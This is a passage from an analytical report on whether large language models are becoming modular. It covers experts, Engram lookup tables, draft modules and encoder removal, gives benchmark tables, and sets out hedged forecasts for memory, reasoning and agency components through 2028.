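| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 384 per layer | 196 billion | Vision encoder, draft module, encoder and decoder halves |

A draft module guesses the next few tokens so that the main model can check them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. It may be the most separable part in the table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes training it with the backbone frozen, and removing it would slow the model down without taking away any ability, because it only predicts what the main model would write. The number of parts is therefore a poor measure of how far a model divides its abilities.

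Experts are the most common of these parts in large models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes many small experts with a router as the standard design, and lists more ambitious designs as unsettled. In one of these, all layers would share a single set of experts, so the model wouldn't have to learn the same ability several times. This would come closer to meeting the reuse criterion than anything in the table, but nobody has tested it in a very large training run.

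The closed laboratories disclose much less. The Gemma report reproduces a leaderboard from June 2026 that lists the type and size of every open model but neither for Claude Fable 5. Google has described Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture of experts without giving its size. OpenAI disclosed GPT-5's router, and Anthropic documents Claude Code's harness but not the network inside it. The evidence on adoption therefore comes from open models, mostly Chinese ones, and closed models could be ahead of them or moving in the opposite direction.

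### Pressures towards separate parts

The strongest pressure toward more modular models is the price of memory. Engram's tables can sit in ordinary server memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory. Experts are harder to move there, because the router can't select them until the model has computed the hidden state. Chen and colleagues found that on a machine with eight GPUs, V4.1-Flash's tables would take up 23.6 GiB of each GPU's memory. Moving them to ordinary memory left nine times as much room for the model's record of the current text.

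Outside users already run models this way. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) used a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that occupied 115 GiB, with 48 GiB of that in ordinary memory. Several servers could also share one table. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, simulated this with two small models because DeepSeek had not yet released Engram weights. Adding the lookups slowed the models by 7 to 8 per cent, and moving the table from local memory to a shared pool slowed them by about 1 per cent more.

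Tables need so few resources that they can be worth adding even if they don't beat experts, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that tables beat extra experts only in models that already had many experts, and they advise giving tables no more than half of the parameters. The tables' advantage lasted longer in wider models. When the Qwen team replaced some experts with tables and kept the total size fixed, the loss was lowest with 25 per cent of the parameters in tables, close to the best share Cheng and colleagues had found. But the average score on nine benchmarks was 58.2 per cent, slightly below the 58.5 per cent of a model with experts alone.

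The team then added tables without removing anything. Sizes are multiples of the ordinary vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and scores are percentages:

| Table size | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH (competition problems) | C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 66.9 |
| 20× | 1.553 | 53.3 | 37.4 | 71.8 |
| 50× | 1.541 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 72.1 |
| 100× | 1.534 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 73.8 |
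| 200× | 1.526 | 53.3 | 35.3 | 74.9 |

The smallest table provided most of the benefit. Larger tables kept lowering the loss but mainly helped with Chinese questions, so developers have little reason to make tables so large that they make up most of a model.

Some of the benefit may be possible without a table. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averaged the vectors that a model already has for its last few tokens and added the result to the hidden state where the two were similar. This needed no training and stored nothing new, yet it raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six small models. Scores on PopQA, which tests obscure facts, rose by at most 0.3 points. It seems that adding information about recent tokens helps by itself, and that only factual recall needs a table.

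Developers would also like to correct facts without retraining. This is harder with Engram than it looks, because unrelated phrases share its rows and the backbone may also store the old fact. TF-Engram, a system cited by Chen and colleagues, builds its phrase memories without training, which makes it closer to a store that someone could update independently. For now, correcting facts through a search tool or a text file is much easier.

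Agents create a different pressure, which is to separate stages of processing rather than abilities. They read far more than they write, because the model has to process the output of every command they run. DeepSeek gives this as its reason for splitting V4.1-Flash into halves.

The wish to remove dangerous knowledge has had the least effect so far. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash set new records for open models on cybersecurity tests, and it encourages people to use these abilities responsibly. It could instead have trained the riskiest knowledge into removable weights, as in gradient masking, and published the model without them. None of the parts in the adoption table serves this purpose. One reason is probably that the method has been tested for this only on very small models. Another is that finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to attack. A law that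 made developers liable for what their open models can do might quickly give them more reason to remove such knowledge.

### Pressures towards one shared network

Google removed the vision and audio encoders from Gemma 4 12B, though its sister models still have them. A single matrix of 35 million parameters replaced the vision encoder, which had 550 million. The model translates speech about as well as the smaller E4B, which has an audio encoder. On a standard measure of translation quality, the 12B model scored 50.5 for Russian and 41.9 for German, compared with E4B's 49.4 and 42.0. The comparison isn't clean because the 12B model has a much larger main network, but it shows that a general network can take over the work of a specialized component.

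Lookup tables have a related weakness. A table indexed by words has nothing to look up for images or sound, so it will cover less of the input as models handle more of both. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search, and reports that removing its per-layer table improved scores by 0.69 points on video and 0.61 on visual documents. These gains are small, and they may not carry over to models that write answers, which this one doesn't.

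Training can also merge specialists. In the last stage of training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek had a single student model learn from separate teacher models that were strong in different domains. DeepSeek could have kept the teachers and used a router to choose among them, but a single student is cheaper to run and can use several skills on the same problem.

Separate parts make training more complicated too. DeepSeek moved the Engram tables back into GPU memory during reinforcement learning, partly because fragmentation of ordinary memory could make the runs fail. The Qwen team found that a narrow interface can seem harmless in a base model but reduce quality after post-training. Its model splits the residual stream into four parallel branches. In trained models, one branch carried information from early layers to much later ones while the other three stayed local, although nobody had assigned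 them these roles. When the team let each block read only two of the branches, pre-training scores hardly changed, but quality fell clearly after post-training, so the team dropped the idea.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general argument against hand-designed structure in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually worked better. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small recent example, since an ordinary transformer performed nearly as well as its two brain-inspired modules.

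The argument is weaker against parts whose contents are learned. Sutton's own design for an agent has four such parts: perception, a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, and a model of the world. Engram is also a designed part whose contents are learned in training. The argument is stronger against deciding in advance that one expert will handle social reasoning.

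### What researchers expect

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted in June 2025 that companies would race to build a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that sacrifices encyclopaedic knowledge for ability. That October, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that current models rely too much on memorised text and might reason better if they had to look things up.

Recent models have moved partway in this direction. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 6 billion parameters per token and beats a predecessor that used 17 billion on eight of 14 benchmarks. But it still has well over 100 billion parameters in its experts, and nobody has shown that a search engine could replace them. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash falls behind much larger models on scientific agent tasks because those tasks require expert knowledge. On one such benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31 per cent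 and Claude Opus 5 scored 52. An agent without that knowledge may be unable to identify what it needs to look up.

Others want more structure than Karpathy does. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company based on world models, which fits his design for separate modules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in July 2025 that language models had improved partly by calling on symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and that this vindicated his long-standing case for hybrid systems. The tools do help, but they are mostly ordinary software outside the network, so their success doesn't show that the network itself should have symbolic parts.

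Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told the *Latent Space* podcast in June 2025 that reasoning models had made many elaborate agent systems unnecessary, and that better models would replace much of the remaining scaffolding, including routers. GPT-5 launched with a router two months later, which seemed to count against his prediction, but OpenAI later scaled back automatic routing. Better models also made context resets and sprints unnecessary in Anthropic's harness, as he predicted.

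DeepSeek's stated plan is somewhere in between. It wants "model-harness co-design", in which it develops the model and the software around it together. The two would remain distinct parts but depend more on each other.

### Memory, reasoning and agency

These forces affect some functions more than others, so a single forecast for "modularity" would hide the differences. The probabilities below are for designed modularity and are rough judgements based on less than a year of adoption. There is little basis for predicting emergent modularity, which didn't rise consistently with size in the six models Han and colleagues studied.

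The case for separation is strongest for memory. The cost advantage is large, and three companies have shipped large lookup tables. There is perhaps a 65 per cent chance that most developers of leading open models will include a lookup memory by the end of 2028. A table that can be replaced without retraining the model is much less likely, at about 20 per cent. It would need an interface that stays the same between models, and developers who train the table and the model together have no reason to keep the interface stable.

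A separate reasoning component has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of becoming standard by then. V4.1-Flash controls its reasoning with a single number. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight difficult benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent. DeepSeek trained the model on only a few of these effort levels, but the levels in between also work. This smooth variation suggests one process running for longer, not a separate component switching on. The economic case for a separate component is also weak, because reasoning needs the GPU's fast computation and can't move to cheaper hardware as a table can.

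Agency is already divided between the network and its harness, and more of it is being trained into the network. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained V4's agent behaviour with reinforcement learning on real tools, using a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at once. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash for teamwork, in which one agent can create others and give them tasks. The reward included a bonus for delegating and communicating.

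The strongest teams completed 30 per cent of attempts on a programming benchmark, compared with 20 per cent for the strongest single agents given the same eight hours. These results are preliminary, and the teams and single agents may have used different amounts of computation. The harness still supplies the mailbox and the task board, but the decision to delegate now comes from trained weights.

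Permissions, logs and project files will almost certainly stay in the harness. A separately trained planner has perhaps a 15 per cent chance of becoming standard in general-purpose language agents by the end of 2028. Separately trained planners are already common in robots, because balance and grasping need far faster responses than a large model can give.

### Signs to watch

| Function | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
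|---|---|---|
| Memory | A developer sells or updates a table apart from its model, or one table works with two different backbones | New models drop their tables, or the benefit shrinks as they read more images and sound |
| Reasoning | A reasoning component beats an ordinary network of the same size when developers train both from scratch | One model with an effort setting replaces the remaining pairs of fast and slow models |
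| Agency | A planner works with other companies' models without further training | Harness functions such as delegating or summarising disappear, or models start to fail in harnesses they didn't train in |

Switching a table off and measuring how the model's performance changes will be a better guide to modularity than parameter counts, because a company can double the size of a table that the model hardly uses.

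The next evidence may come from DeepSeek, which calls V4.1-Flash the smallest model in a new family and has said that a V4.1-Pro will follow. If the larger model keeps Engram, that would be evidence that the memory is worth including at two model sizes. A new Engram table for the existing V4.1-Flash, released without changes to the backbone, would be much stronger evidence of modularity than another model with a table built in.
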